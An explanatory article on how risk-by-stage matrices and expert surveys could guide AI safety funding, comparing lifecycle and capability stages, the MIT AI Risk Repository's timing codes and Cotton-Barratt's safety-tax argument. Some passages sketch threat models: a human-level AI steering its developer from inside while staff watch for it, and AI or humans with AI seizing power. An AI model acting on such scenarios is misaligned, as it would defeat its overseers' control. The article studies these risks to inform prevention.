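# Risk-by-development-stage matrices for setting AI safety priorities

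## What a risk-by-stage matrix is and what its scores mean

A risk-by-stage matrix is a table for comparing the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Each row is a risk domain, meaning one kind of harm from AI, such as misuse (people deliberately using AI to do harm) or misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers or users did not intend). Each column is a stage of AI development. Experts give each cell an importance score, a number for how much that risk matters at that stage. Funders of AI safety, the research and policy work that tries to prevent such harms, can use the scores to decide what to fund.

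Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main partner, Good Ventures, according to its staff in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Such a funder would like to know how much risk the next dollar would remove, and whether it would remove more elsewhere. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) listed uncertainty about that question as one of three bottlenecks in technical safety research, along with shortages of money and skilled researchers.

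The columns show how each risk may change as AI develops. A risk that hardly exists today may become the main one later, and research to reduce it may take years, so a funder who ranks only the risks of present systems could start too late. Thinking only about distant systems could also lead a funder to neglect people AI is harming now.

In this invented example, scores run from 1 (matters little) to 5 (matters a great deal). Concentration of power means a small group using AI to gain control over everyone else, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

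| Risk domain (invented scores) | Today's systems | Human-level AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Misuse | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Concentration of power | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The 2 in the top-left cell means that the imaginary experts see misalignment in today's systems as a fairly small concern. Across the three stages, the score for misalignment rises from 2 to 5, misuse stays at 4 and then drops to 3, and concentration of power rises from 2 to 4 and stays there. Misuse scores highest for today's systems, all three risks tie at human-level AI, and misalignment scores highest at superintelligence. The row totals are 11 for misalignment, 11 for misuse and 10 for concentration of power.

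### Two meanings of "stage"

The columns in the example are capability stages, which are periods that differ in what the most capable AI can do. Many writers instead use "stage of AI development" to mean a lifecycle stage, which is a step in making and using one AI system, such as its training, its deployment to users or its spread through the economy.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for people who audit AI systems, tags every risk by lifecycle stage as preprocessing (collecting and curating data), in-processing (training and tuning the model) or postprocessing (deployment and monitoring). The tag marks where a risk "surfaces or is best assessed". This helps auditors, who need to know which risks they can check with the materials they have. It is less useful to a funder, because a problem may begin at one stage and become detectable at another. A model can pick up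 a flaw in training that nobody notices until customers use it, and a grant to prevent the flaw would go to different people than a grant to catch it.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) uses coarser stages. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications and codes the 1,480 with enough information as arising before deployment, after deployment, or at both or an unspecified time. About 62 percent of the coded risks fall after deployment and 13 percent before it. These percentages measure how often earlier writers listed such risks, not how much harm the risks would do, and Slattery and colleagues make no claim about the right balance. They also acknowledge that dividing risks into before and after deployment is a simplification, since companies now repeatedly deploy, monitor, retrain and re-release a model.

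Capability stages also have a boundary problem, because someone has to decide when "human-level AI" begins. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which questioned people attending a 2026 meeting on threats to humanity's survival, gives a usable definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level AI. It defines AGI as a system, or collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. The automation has to be feasible but need not have been adopted. Several respondents remarked that the definition includes manual jobs and therefore depends on progress in robotics. One would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work. Two experts who agree about everything software will do could therefore start the middle column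 of the example in different years.

AI companies have also published capability levels, but they set them separately for each area of risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts that OpenAI's 2023 framework rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's overall rating was its highest rating in any area. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework also set "critical capability levels" for each area. A model can therefore be at "high" for cybersecurity and "low" for persuasion, whereas a matrix column headed "human-level AI" puts every risk at the same stage.

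These levels are also not importance scores. In OpenAI's later version, "high" covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and "critical" covers those that open an unprecedented kind of route. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that this wording implies a judgement about probability and severity, and criticised OpenAI for not estimating either explicitly.

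The development lifecycle repeats within each capability stage, because developers train and deploy today's systems and would also train and deploy a superintelligent one. An expert asked to score "misuse at deployment" must therefore guess which generation of AI is meant, and one asked to score "misuse under superintelligence" must guess whether the theft of a model during training counts. A funder cannot transfer scores between a table of lifecycle stages and a table of capability stages, and a table that included both would need a third dimension.

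### The resemblance to an ordinary risk matrix

Risk managers already use a table that looks similar, the likelihood-severity matrix, which has the probability of a harm on one axis and its size on the other. Risk analysts have discussed its faults for years. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Priority Risk View* is an example for AI. It plots 24 risks as points, with more severe risks further to the right and more likely ones higher up. A line from each point shows how far experts thought countermeasures would move it. The repository also has a heatmap of the same assessments.

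The axes of a likelihood-severity chart measure danger, so a reader can see which risks are worst from their positions. The axes of a risk-by-stage matrix sort risks by kind and stage, and only the number in each cell shows how much a risk matters. Experts could in principle derive these scores from a separate likelihood-severity chart for each column, but they would then be defining importance in advance as likelihood combined with severity. Surveys of AI experts have also asked about other things.

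### What an importance score can mean

A score can mean expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, then added up. By this measure, a one in ten chance of a million deaths equals a certainty of 100,000 deaths. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact. The paper's own survey of 272 experts measured something close to expected harm. The experts spread their probabilities over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for a five-year period, and the researchers calculated an average severity for each risk.

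A score can also stand for a risk's share of the total. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked researchers to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently cuts it off from most of its potential. The researchers then divided their probability among five scenarios and an "other" category, according to how likely each was to have happened. The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each named scenario and 20 percent for "other". These shares don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, so a researcher who puts the overall danger at 1 percent can give the same answers as one who puts it at 50 percent.

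A funder also can't tell from the shares what to do. One reader of the survey objected that an interested party could learn nothing from it about how to improve the odds. A co-author agreed and replied that the team had asked what might go wrong and had left interventions to other surveys.

Third, a score can mean the value of extra work now. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked whether, "on the current margin", the community working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to each kind of risk. The answers depend on what other people are already doing. One respondent wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it, but could still give it a high score for expected harm. Another considered all the listed issues extremely important and scored them mainly by how neglected they seemed.

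This meaning is the closest to a funder's problem, and it is hard to put into a survey question. A commenter on the results suspected that attendees had understood "margin" in two ways. Some may have imagined a growing budget and voted for more of nearly everything, while others may have imagined a fixed budget, where more for one risk means less for another. The commenter was guessing, but the wording permits both readings, and averaging the two sets of answers would hide the difference between them.

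Finally, a score may express how concerned people are, without being calculated from anything else. Saeri and colleagues also asked their experts to pick the three risks they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030. The resulting ranking partly matched the ranking by severity, with weapons and cyberattacks near the top of both. But overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth by concern and twentieth by severity. This gap may be partly due to who answered, because experts rated severity only in their own fields but chose their top concerns from all 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues suggested that risks outside a person's field may stand out more, or that experts care about things the severity scale did not capture. A funder who followed the concern ranking would give overreliance a higher priority than one who followed the severity ranking.

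Some questions fall between these meanings. O'Brien and colleagues defined a research area's importance as how strongly experts agreed that solving its core problems and applying the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm". This measures the value of solving the problems, regardless of the resources required. Because the scale ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", an expert who was certain of a modest but significant benefit could give a higher score than one who thought an enormous benefit fairly likely.

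### Terms for spending, asking and measuring

Tractability is how much of a problem a given amount of extra work would solve. O'Brien and colleagues asked experts whether spending about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress in each area. The experts rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable at that scale, including protecting AI supply chains and understanding in detail how models reason. The answers might well have changed with a larger budget or a longer period, so a tractability score means little without the budget and period it is based on.

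Neglectedness is how little money and labour a problem already receives. It matters because early grants can often pay for the most obvious useful work, leaving less for later grants to achieve. Marginal value is the good that the next dollar does, rather than the size of the whole problem. Funders often estimate marginal value by combining importance, tractability and neglectedness.

Hardly any of these quantities can be observed directly, so researchers ask experts. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan, an engineer and policy scholar at Carnegie Mellon University, defined expert elicitation as seeking carefully reasoned judgements from experts about an uncertain quantity or process in their field, often as probabilities. He warned against treating it as a cheap replacement for research.

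In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately over several rounds, seeing one another's anonymous answers between rounds and revising their own if they wish. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, first developed the method for military forecasting (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023, *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*). Anonymity keeps prestige and forceful personalities from deciding the result, according to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*. Experts sometimes disagree only because they have understood a definition differently. Saeri and colleagues argued that reading each other's reasons over repeated rounds lets them clear up such misunderstandings, so the disagreement left at the end is more likely to be real.

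How the resulting numbers can be used depends on the type of scale. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) set out the standard distinctions. Numbers on an ordinal scale give only an order. Stevens's example was mineral hardness, where a higher number means a harder mineral, but the numbers don't measure how much harder. Relabeling the points 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 would lose no information, because the order stays the same. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. On a ratio scale, such as length or weight, zero means none of the quantity and ratios are meaningful, so four kilograms is twice as heavy as two.

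Stevens accepted medians for ordinal numbers. He wrote that averages strictly shouldn't be used, because they are wrong to the extent that the steps between numbers are unequal, though he granted that researchers often get fruitful results from them. The steps can be very unequal, as on the severity scale that Saeri and colleagues used. For physical harm, "substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" went up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" meant more than that, so one step up the scale can mean ten thousand times as many victims. The scores in the invented example have no such definitions, and even adding them along a row assumes equal steps.

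Probabilities can be compared as ratios, since 20 percent is twice 10 percent. This makes them easier to calculate with, but they can still be wrong. Stevens observed that a measurement is never better than the procedure used to make it, and Saeri and colleagues described their percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated real-world frequencies.

### How much of the matrix exists

Most published work supplies only part of this pattern. Slattery and colleagues provide rows (seven risk domains divided into 24 subdomains) and a simple before-and-after column, but no scores for likelihood or severity. Saeri and colleagues had experts score the same 24 subdomains. They produced tables with risks down the side and median scores in the cells, but the columns were industries and groups of people, such as users and developers, and the scores measured vulnerability and responsibility.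 The rows also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", as Saeri and colleagues noted, so a funder who added up scores across rows could count the same danger twice.

The available examples are schemes that order risks by lifecycle or capability stage, expert surveys that score risks or areas of work, and a survey on where resources should move.

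## Stages as steps in making and using an AI system: Clare's three steps and related schemes

*My model of how different AI risks fit together* (Clare, 2024) assigns a different risk to each of three steps in an AI system's lifecycle. Training creates a risk of misalignment, because developers may struggle to specify the goals they want a system to learn. Deployment creates a risk of misuse, because people outside the company can now use the system to cause harm. Diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy and government, creates systemic risk, which is the risk of harm from interactions among many AI systems and institutions, even if each system works as intended. For example, companies might hand more and more decisions to AI because their rivals have done so, until people can no longer easily take those decisions back. Clare considers only dangers on a global scale and leaves out biased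 algorithms and scams.

Competition makes all three risks worse in this scheme. A company racing its rivals has a reason to cut short its tests of a new model, release it before the filters for harmful output are ready, and take people out of decisions that AI can make faster. Clare's example is Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, which the company rushed out after seeing the attention ChatGPT was getting.

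Clare introduces each later step by supposing that people have solved the problem before it. Even if training reliably produced systems that do what people want, some people would want to use them for harm, and if safeguards stopped those people, society could still handle the change badly. This is a good argument against treating alignment as the only problem, but it doesn't establish the order in which the risks would arise. Clare expects them to overlap, and notes that a catastrophe from misuse could come first if it requires a less powerful system.

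Laid out as a matrix, the model looks like this:

| Risk domain | Training | Deployment | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Yes | | |
| Misuse | | Yes | |
| Systemic risk | | | Yes |

Only the three diagonal cells of the matrix are filled. If risks really occurred only there, the stage columns would be redundant, because anyone who knew that a risk was misuse would also know its stage. Experts would give only three scores, and a funder could get the same three from a plain list of risks. The columns are useful only if some risks belong in the six empty cells and call for different spending.

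### Risks off the diagonal

An AI system could be misused before it is deployed. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, pointed out that a programmer, a tester or even a janitor with access could sabotage a system during development, and that someone could deliberately train it on unsafe data. He also wrote that hackers commonly break into unfinished software projects and alter or steal the source code, but he was describing software in general and gave no case of a stolen AI model.

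Thieves could also copy an AI model before its release and run it themselves, out of reach of any customer checks the developer had planned. A grant to prevent this would pay for security inside AI companies, while a grant against misuse at deployment might pay for better ways to spot malicious customers. The risk domain is the same in both cells but the work is different, so here a funder does learn something new from the stage.

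Some of Clare's own examples also fall off the diagonal. Clare uses the Bing chatbot as an example of misalignment from training, but the public encountered its sometimes frightening behaviour after release. Under diffusion, Clare worries that people won't be able to describe fully what they want from the AI systems running companies and governments, so these systems will raise profits or win elections by manipulating people. This is similar to the difficulty of specifying goals that Clare lists under training, so it could just as well go in the cell for misalignment at diffusion.

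Some systemic harms begin before a system is released. Slattery and colleagues include the electricity and water that AI training consumes, and the danger that only a few companies or governments will be able to afford the computing power and data for the most advanced systems. At least four of the six empty cells could therefore be filled. Clare's diagonal is more plausible as a claim about where each risk is most typical, and Clare acknowledges that the boundaries are blurry.

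Competition between companies doesn't fit in a single cell because it affects all three steps. A grant that reduced this competition might lower the risk a little at each step, but experts who scored the cells one at a time could easily miss the grant's value.

### Yampolskiy's table and the MIT timing codes

Yampolskiy's paper contains an early grid of this kind, with eight cells. One axis is timing, before or after deployment. The other is cause: someone makes the system dangerous on purpose, someone does so by mistake, the danger comes from the system's surroundings, or the system becomes dangerous by modifying itself. For instance, hacking a deployed system falls under "on purpose, after deployment", and a cosmic ray flipping a bit in its hardware falls under "environment, after deployment".

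The table has no scores. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) observes that Yampolskiy wanted to cover every path to a dangerous system, regardless of its likelihood or severity. A hostile AI program received in a signal from space therefore gets a cell, just as a design mistake does. Yampolskiy thought AI that people make malevolent on purpose mattered most, but that priority covers both timing rows, so he was ranking by cause, not by stage.

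He also admitted that problems can enter both before and after deployment, and that most of his examples would fit several categories. For AI that improves itself, he called the boundary between these stages "very blurry" and suggested dividing them at the point where the AI reaches human-level intelligence, which is a division by capability stage.

Slattery and colleagues started from this table when they built the causal codes for the MIT AI Risk Repository. Their coders had trouble deciding what counted as a "cause", so the team replaced that axis with two simpler questions, about who or what causes the risk and whether the outcome is intended. They kept the timing axis, but Yampolskiy had not defined deployment, so they took it to mean that end users, not just developers, are using the product.

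In the March 2026 version, 245 entries (14 percent) have no causal codes. The team found too little information in 136 of them and judged that another 87 were not risks under its definition. Of the coded risks, 25 percent have their timing coded as "other", which covers both periods or no clear time. Even excluding those 87 entries, about a third of the collection has no definite stage.

The share of risks assigned to each stage has barely changed. Development has gone from 10 percent in the first version to 13 percent now, and deployment from 65 to 62 percent, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* for the earlier figures. The collection has grown from the 43 documents of the original search to 74, but it still includes the original documents, which explains some of the stability.

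Slattery and colleagues also broke the timing codes down by kind of risk. The result is a real risk-by-stage table, although its cells contain shares of listed risks, not importance scores. These are some of its rows, which may not add up to 100 because of rounding:

| Kind of risk | Before deployment | After deployment | Both or unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 18% | 33% | 48% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3% | 89% | 9% |
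| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | 23% | 58% | 20% |
| Concentration of power | 4% | 49% | 47% |
| Competition between developers | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| Governance failure | 40% | 28% | 33% |
| Environmental harm | 15% | 38% | 46% |

The table gives a rough test of how much the stage adds to knowing the kind of risk. Guessing the most common timing code for each kind of risk would be right for 89 percent of the entries on cyberattacks and weapons, so the stage adds little there, much as Clare's diagonal implies. The same method would be right for only 48 percent of the entries on misalignment and 40 percent of those on governance failure. The table gives little support to Clare's pairing of misalignment with training, since only 18 percent of the misalignment entries fall before deployment.

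Some of that spread is probably just vagueness. The most common code for misalignment is "Other", which covers both writers who argued that the danger is present throughout a system's life and writers who never mentioned timing.

### Where a risk arises, where it does harm and where work can prevent it

The timing codes also classify some risks by when they originate and others by when they cause harm. Slattery and colleagues give security flaws from coding errors as an example of a risk before deployment, though attackers may exploit those flaws only after release. Their example of a risk after deployment is the misuse of AI for harmful purposes, though the model may have gained the dangerous ability in training.

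Yampolskiy's table has the same problem. He defined timing as the stage at which a system acquires its undesirable properties. But his category of mistakes after deployment includes undetected bugs and misaligned goals that a system "may still contain" when it goes into use. By his definition, those belong with mistakes before deployment.

A funder also needs to identify a third stage, the one at which work can prevent the harm. This stage may be the same as either of the other two or lie between them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers a way to distinguish the three stages. It describes six catastrophic risks as pathways from a hazard (a potential source of harm) through an event to its consequences. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is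 the release of a weapon's agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

The hazard in this pathway can exist as soon as training ends, but the deaths would come after someone had used the model and built the weapon. In between, developers can apply Chin's measures against intentional harm and dangerous capabilities by testing the model's capabilities, securing it against theft, checking who their customers are, and detecting and disrupting malicious use. A funder could overlook customer checks and action against malicious use if an expert filed the risk under training, because the capability arises there, or overlook the testing and security that have to come earlier if the expert filed it under deployment.

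Chin reviewed Yampolskiy's timing axis but did not include stage among the paper's seven dimensions for describing a risk. Those dimensions include whether anyone intends the harm and whether it comes from a model's abilities or its failures. Chin uses pathways to show the order of events, which suits a risk with several points of intervention better than a single stage column does.

The same confusion arises in studies of policy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the repository, used language models to find which of six lifecycle stages governance documents cover, from planning and design to operation and monitoring. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that worked on the project, reported in its notice *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) that the group had mapped more than 1,000 documents by its 2026 update. The documents mentioned risks most often at deployment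 and operation, and less often at data collection. The MIT group concluded that policy favours late controls over early intervention and recommended more attention to the data stage.

That may be good advice, but counts of mentions are weak evidence for it. A law may mention a risk at deployment because people get hurt there, or because regulators can inspect a product most easily once it is on sale. Neither reason helps a funder judge whether work on training data would prevent more harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative itself describes the patterns in its data as indicative and in need of further analysis.

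### A grid of work instead of risks

Roman Leventov, a writer on AI safety, proposed a grid that comes closer to the stage of prevention because it classifies research and other safety work. Its rows are six levels of system, from a single AI model to the whole of civilisation. Its columns are four stages: design, manufacturing and deployment, operations, and evolution. Evolution means long-term change, such as a safety laboratory gradually shifting to work that mainly makes AI more capable.

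Leventov sorted several established research areas into the grid. Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily check. Interpretability studies what happens inside a model, evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, and threat modelling works out how AI could cause harm. His placements fill the grid as follows:

| Level of system | Design | Manufacturing and deployment | Operations | Evolution |
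|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single AI system | Interpretability, alignment theory | Scalable oversight, interpretability, alignment theory, evaluations | Alignment theory, evaluations | |
| AI company | | | | |
| Person working with AI | | | | |
| System of several AIs | | Threat modelling (rarely) | Threat modelling (rarely) | Threat modelling (rarely) |
| Group or society of people and AIs | Governance | Threat modelling | Threat modelling, governance | Threat modelling |
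| Whole civilisation | Governance | Threat modelling | Threat modelling, governance | Threat modelling |

Ten of the 24 cells are empty, including every cell for AI companies and for people working with AI. None of the areas Leventov sorted belongs in these cells, though people may still be working on them. He had work in mind for some of the gaps, such as the organisational design and charters of AI companies. A funder could use a grid like this to look for neglected work, but would need figures on money and staff to show that an empty cell is neglected.

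The grid helps much less in choosing between cells. It has no scores, and Leventov held that almost all cells contain something interesting to research and that none is "too early" to consider. He thought operations and evolution get too little attention, because he saw alignment as continuing work rather than a problem to solve once. But a funder who agreed with him would still not know whether to pay for evaluations of today's models or for studies of how societies change over generations.

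Many areas also cover several cells. Alignment theory takes up three of the four columns for a single AI system, so a funder who added up spending by column would have to split a grant for it or count the grant three times.

### What makes a set of stages usable

Experts who score cells need to agree on which cell they are scoring. The stages therefore must not overlap, so that no risk is scored in two columns, and must cover the whole life of a system, so that no risk is left out. Two people working separately must also be able to put the same risk in the same column.

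None of these schemes clearly passes on all three counts. Clare's steps start with training and have no obvious place for decisions about what to build. Leventov has a column for design but combines training and deployment in the next one, though a funder would often want to separate them. The MIT timing codes don't overlap and they cover everything, but only because an "other" code takes whatever doesn't fit. Adding more stages doesn't necessarily help. In the MIT map of governance documents, five kinds of risk, including privacy violations, security flaws and a lack of transparency, appeared at all six stages.

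Where a risk falls in the matrix also depends on the definition of deployment. If deployment begins when end users get access, a company that uses an unreleased model for its own research has not yet deployed it, however heavily the company relies on it. A misaligned model could do serious damage during this internal use, and that risk would be in the same column as mistakes in data collection.

Agreement between raters is the easiest of the three conditions to test, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested it for their codes. One person coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. When the team checked agreement on which documents to include, two screeners made the same decision on 21 of 23 articles, but that is a different task from judging when a risk occurs.

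A proper test would have to account for chance agreement. Two raters who ignored the descriptions and assigned the three timing codes at random, in the proportions 62, 13 and 25 percent, would still agree 46 percent of the time (0.62² + 0.13² + 0.25²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, subtracts this chance level from the observed agreement and divides the result by the largest possible gain over chance. Raters who agreed on 70 percent of risks would have a kappa of only (0.70 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.44.

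Raters would probably agree more often if each boundary between stages were a dated event, such as the first time anyone outside the company could use a particular version of a model. They would also need to know whether to classify a risk by the stage at which it originates, causes harm or can be prevented. Otherwise, two raters could agree on every fact about a model stolen before release and still choose different columns, one based on when the theft happened and the other on when the damage did. A matrix for funding decisions could score each stage by how effectively work done then would reduce the harm from a risk, whenever that harm occurs. Model theft would then score highly before release, because the developer can do little to control a copy once someone else has it.

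## Stages as levels of AI capability: where the danger is thought to peak

If each column stands for a level of AI capability, the scores depend on how the danger changes as AI becomes more capable. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes about existential risk, thinks the danger will rise and then fall, peaking after human-level AI but before the most powerful systems. If he is right, the highest score for misalignment belongs in one of the middle columns.

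### The safety tax

His argument rests on an idea that *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) developed for dangerous technologies in general. Some safety problems have a solution that people find once and then apply cheaply, such as using fire-resistant materials in buildings. Others, such as computer security, never end, because each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new openings and defenders have to keep spending. Many problems are a bit of both, and Cotton-Barratt wanted one description to cover them all.

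Let C be the capability of a technology and S(C) the level of safety that would avert the danger at that capability. If people solve the problem once and for all, S rises and then levels off. If the problem is ongoing, S keeps climbing. Cotton-Barratt measures both quantities by the money or labour it takes to reach them, which allows him to divide one by the other. The safety tax is the ratio:

T(C) = S(C) / C

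At a tax of 10 percent, developers who have spent $10 billion on making a technology more capable need to have spent $1 billion on making it safe. Because these are running totals, a rising tax requires developers to spend more on safety per additional dollar of capability spending than the tax rate suggests. Suppose the tax is 10 percent when capability spending reaches $10 billion and 50 percent when it reaches $100 billion (both figures are invented). Total safety spending must then grow from $1 billion to $50 billion while capability spending grows by $90 billion, which is about 54 cents on safety for every additional dollar on capability. If the tax then falls back to 10 percent by $1 trillion, developers need to spend less than 6 cents per additional dollar between $100 billion and $1 trillion.

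Cotton-Barratt expects a peak because the tax should be modest at both ends. A weak technology can't do much harm, and once nothing important is left to discover about the technology, the tax covers only the precautions themselves. In between, it also covers the research to find out which precautions work. He allows that there could be several peaks, or that the tax might never rise above its final level if researchers finish the safety work before they finish making the technology efficient.

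In his view, whether people will manage to pay the tax depends most on how high it peaks, then on how suddenly the peak arrives and how long it lasts. A tax that never exceeds 0.1 percent should be fairly easy to pay, but one that reaches a thousand times capability spending would take very serious coordination between developers.

Safety comes in degrees, so Cotton-Barratt also draws contours, each showing the tax that would keep risk down to a particular level. The actual risk at a stage depends on how much people spend on safety as well as on the tax, so the stage with the highest tax isn't necessarily the riskiest. A stage that needs heavy spending could be safer than one that needs little, if only the first gets what it needs. An expert who scores a column is therefore also predicting how companies and governments will behave.

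### Why the peak might come after human-level AI

Cotton-Barratt applied the idea to AI in a second post on his blog, *Strange Cities*, four days after the first. AI is unusual because it can do research. Unlike better solar panels, better AI can help people study the technology's dangers or negotiate a treaty about them. At some point AI will probably do most of the work of improving AI and of making it safe, and the tax will then depend on which kind of work it speeds up more.

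He thinks the existential danger from early human-level AI is fairly low. A system about as clever as a person would struggle to build up its own power, or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret, since that takes a great deal of computing power and something like a large organisation. It could try to steer the company that made it from the inside, but the staff could watch for this, and the company would have far more physical power. If something went badly wrong, the damage would be more likely to stop short of an existential catastrophe than with a stronger system.

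Mildly or moderately superintelligent systems could do much more damage than weaker systems, and this is also the stage when capability and safety research are most likely to advance at different rates. Before then, every field moves at roughly human speed, so capability research can't get too far ahead of safety research. In the middle stage, AI might be superhuman at some kinds of research and still poor at others. Cotton-Barratt concedes that this could just as well put safety ahead, but he suspects capability will lead because it is easier to measure, and automated researchers make faster progress when they have a clear measure to improve. Good safety research may also require a kind of philosophical judgement that capability research doesn't.

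He expects the tax to have fallen by the time of strong superintelligence. Researchers, many of them AI systems, would have had plenty of practice aligning powerful AI and would probably have a general theory of how to do it. AI could then speed up whichever field people assigned computing power to. People would also understand the dangers of each technical path better, which should make it easier for rivals to agree on burdensome precautions.

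Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in this picture, and he doesn't conclude that all safety work should move to the middle period. He wants work on early human-level AI to continue, because that stage comes first and nobody can go back to fix it later. For the peak, he recommends laying the political groundwork for expensive safety measures and speeding up uses of AI that would help people get through the period. Funders could pay for both today.

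### Objections to a single peak

The case for a low early risk is mostly about what an AI could do by itself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that people could use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. They expect this danger to come before that of AI seizing power by itself, because a takeover is surely easier with the help of willing humans who already have some power. This seems right to the extent that those humans start with armies, money or public office. Misalignment risk could still peak where Cotton-Barratt puts it, but the row for concentration of power would peak in an earlier column, so a single curve couldn't supply the scores for both rows.

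*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) challenges the low early score on different grounds. It argues that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose some control, and that this has long been possible. But it also distinguishes levels of control, and losing control at a less crucial level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a company that can't explain its own pricing software may still be able to switch it off. Cotton-Barratt was discussing only existential risk, so the two positions are compatible. An expert who counts all serious harm could reasonably score the early columns higher than he would.

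The fall in danger at the end is harder to defend. One reader of Cotton-Barratt's second post doubted that superintelligent AI would be good at philosophy unless its developers worked at it, and put the chance at 30 or 40 percent even if the AI were trying to do what people wanted. AI had done better in subjects with clear right answers, such as chemistry, than in essay writing, and philosophy has few clear answers. Cotton-Barratt replied that his argument needs AI to have only a weaker skill, the ability to reason well about factual questions whose answers nobody can yet test. He thinks alignment is less likely to fail later if developers have kept AI aligned until it has that skill.

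That reply, like most of the case for a low final tax, assumes that things have gone well up to that point. The theory and practice that make strong superintelligence safer come from people and AI systems that got through the middle period. An expert could therefore give superintelligence a low score by assuming that civilisation reaches it safely, or a high score by assuming that it arrives tomorrow. Whoever writes the instructions for the matrix would have to specify which assumption to use.

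Cotton-Barratt also raises a difficulty with timing in his own model. Some safety work may only be possible once AI reaches a certain level, because researchers need the systems to work with. Other work may take years, however much money it gets. A funder can't distinguish these two kinds of work from a ratio of total spending.

### Problems that better AI could solve later

MacAskill, a philosopher, and Moorhouse describe an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up research so much that a century of technological progress could happen in a decade or less. This would bring a series of problems, including new weapons, AI-backed dictatorships, competition for resources in space and the question of how to treat digital minds.

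A sceptic could say that alignment is the only one of these problems that needs attention now, and so the only one a funder should pay for. If superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and the other problems won't matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to deal with them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, money spent now on searching by hand will make a difference only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or technology that shapes people's preferences, since both will probably come late. They would still like at least a few people to become experts in these areas.

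They reject the argument in cases where a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. AI systems might damage a society's ability to reason together before anyone can use AI to govern those systems well. A group that seizes power with intermediate AI would also control the superintelligence that comes later, so nobody else could use it to put things right.

Other problems arrive late but can only be influenced early. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that may affect how many drones armies build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, even with superintelligent help. Politicians and company heads also serve for years, so choices made today affect who will be in charge when superintelligence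 arrives.

Some agreements are possible only before anyone knows who will win a race to superintelligence, because the winner has no reason to sign afterward. Suppose two countries each think they have some chance of winning and controlling everything. A country may prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them, because each additional share does less good than the one before. Both countries could therefore gain from agreeing in advance to share.

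Early work can also change when and how AI helps. People could collect data that brings a useful kind of AI a few months sooner, or change procurement rules so that officials are allowed to use it. They could also influence whether AI advisers flatter politicians or challenge them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think even a few months would matter a lot when everything else is changing so fast.

### What this does to a column's score

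A problem that arises late can therefore be very serious and still need little work now. This invented example compares two risks in units of expected harm and assumes that a funder could spend the same amount on either one today.

| Risk (invented numbers) | Harm if nobody acts | Harm after later work only | Harm after work now and later | Harm removed by working now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A late risk that later AI can mostly solve | 100 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
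| An early risk that later AI can't undo | 20 | 15 | 11 | 4 |

The late-stage risk is five times as bad as the early-stage one, but the grant does four times as much good when spent on the early-stage one. Experts who scored the matrix's cells by expected harm would wrongly send the money to the late-stage risk.

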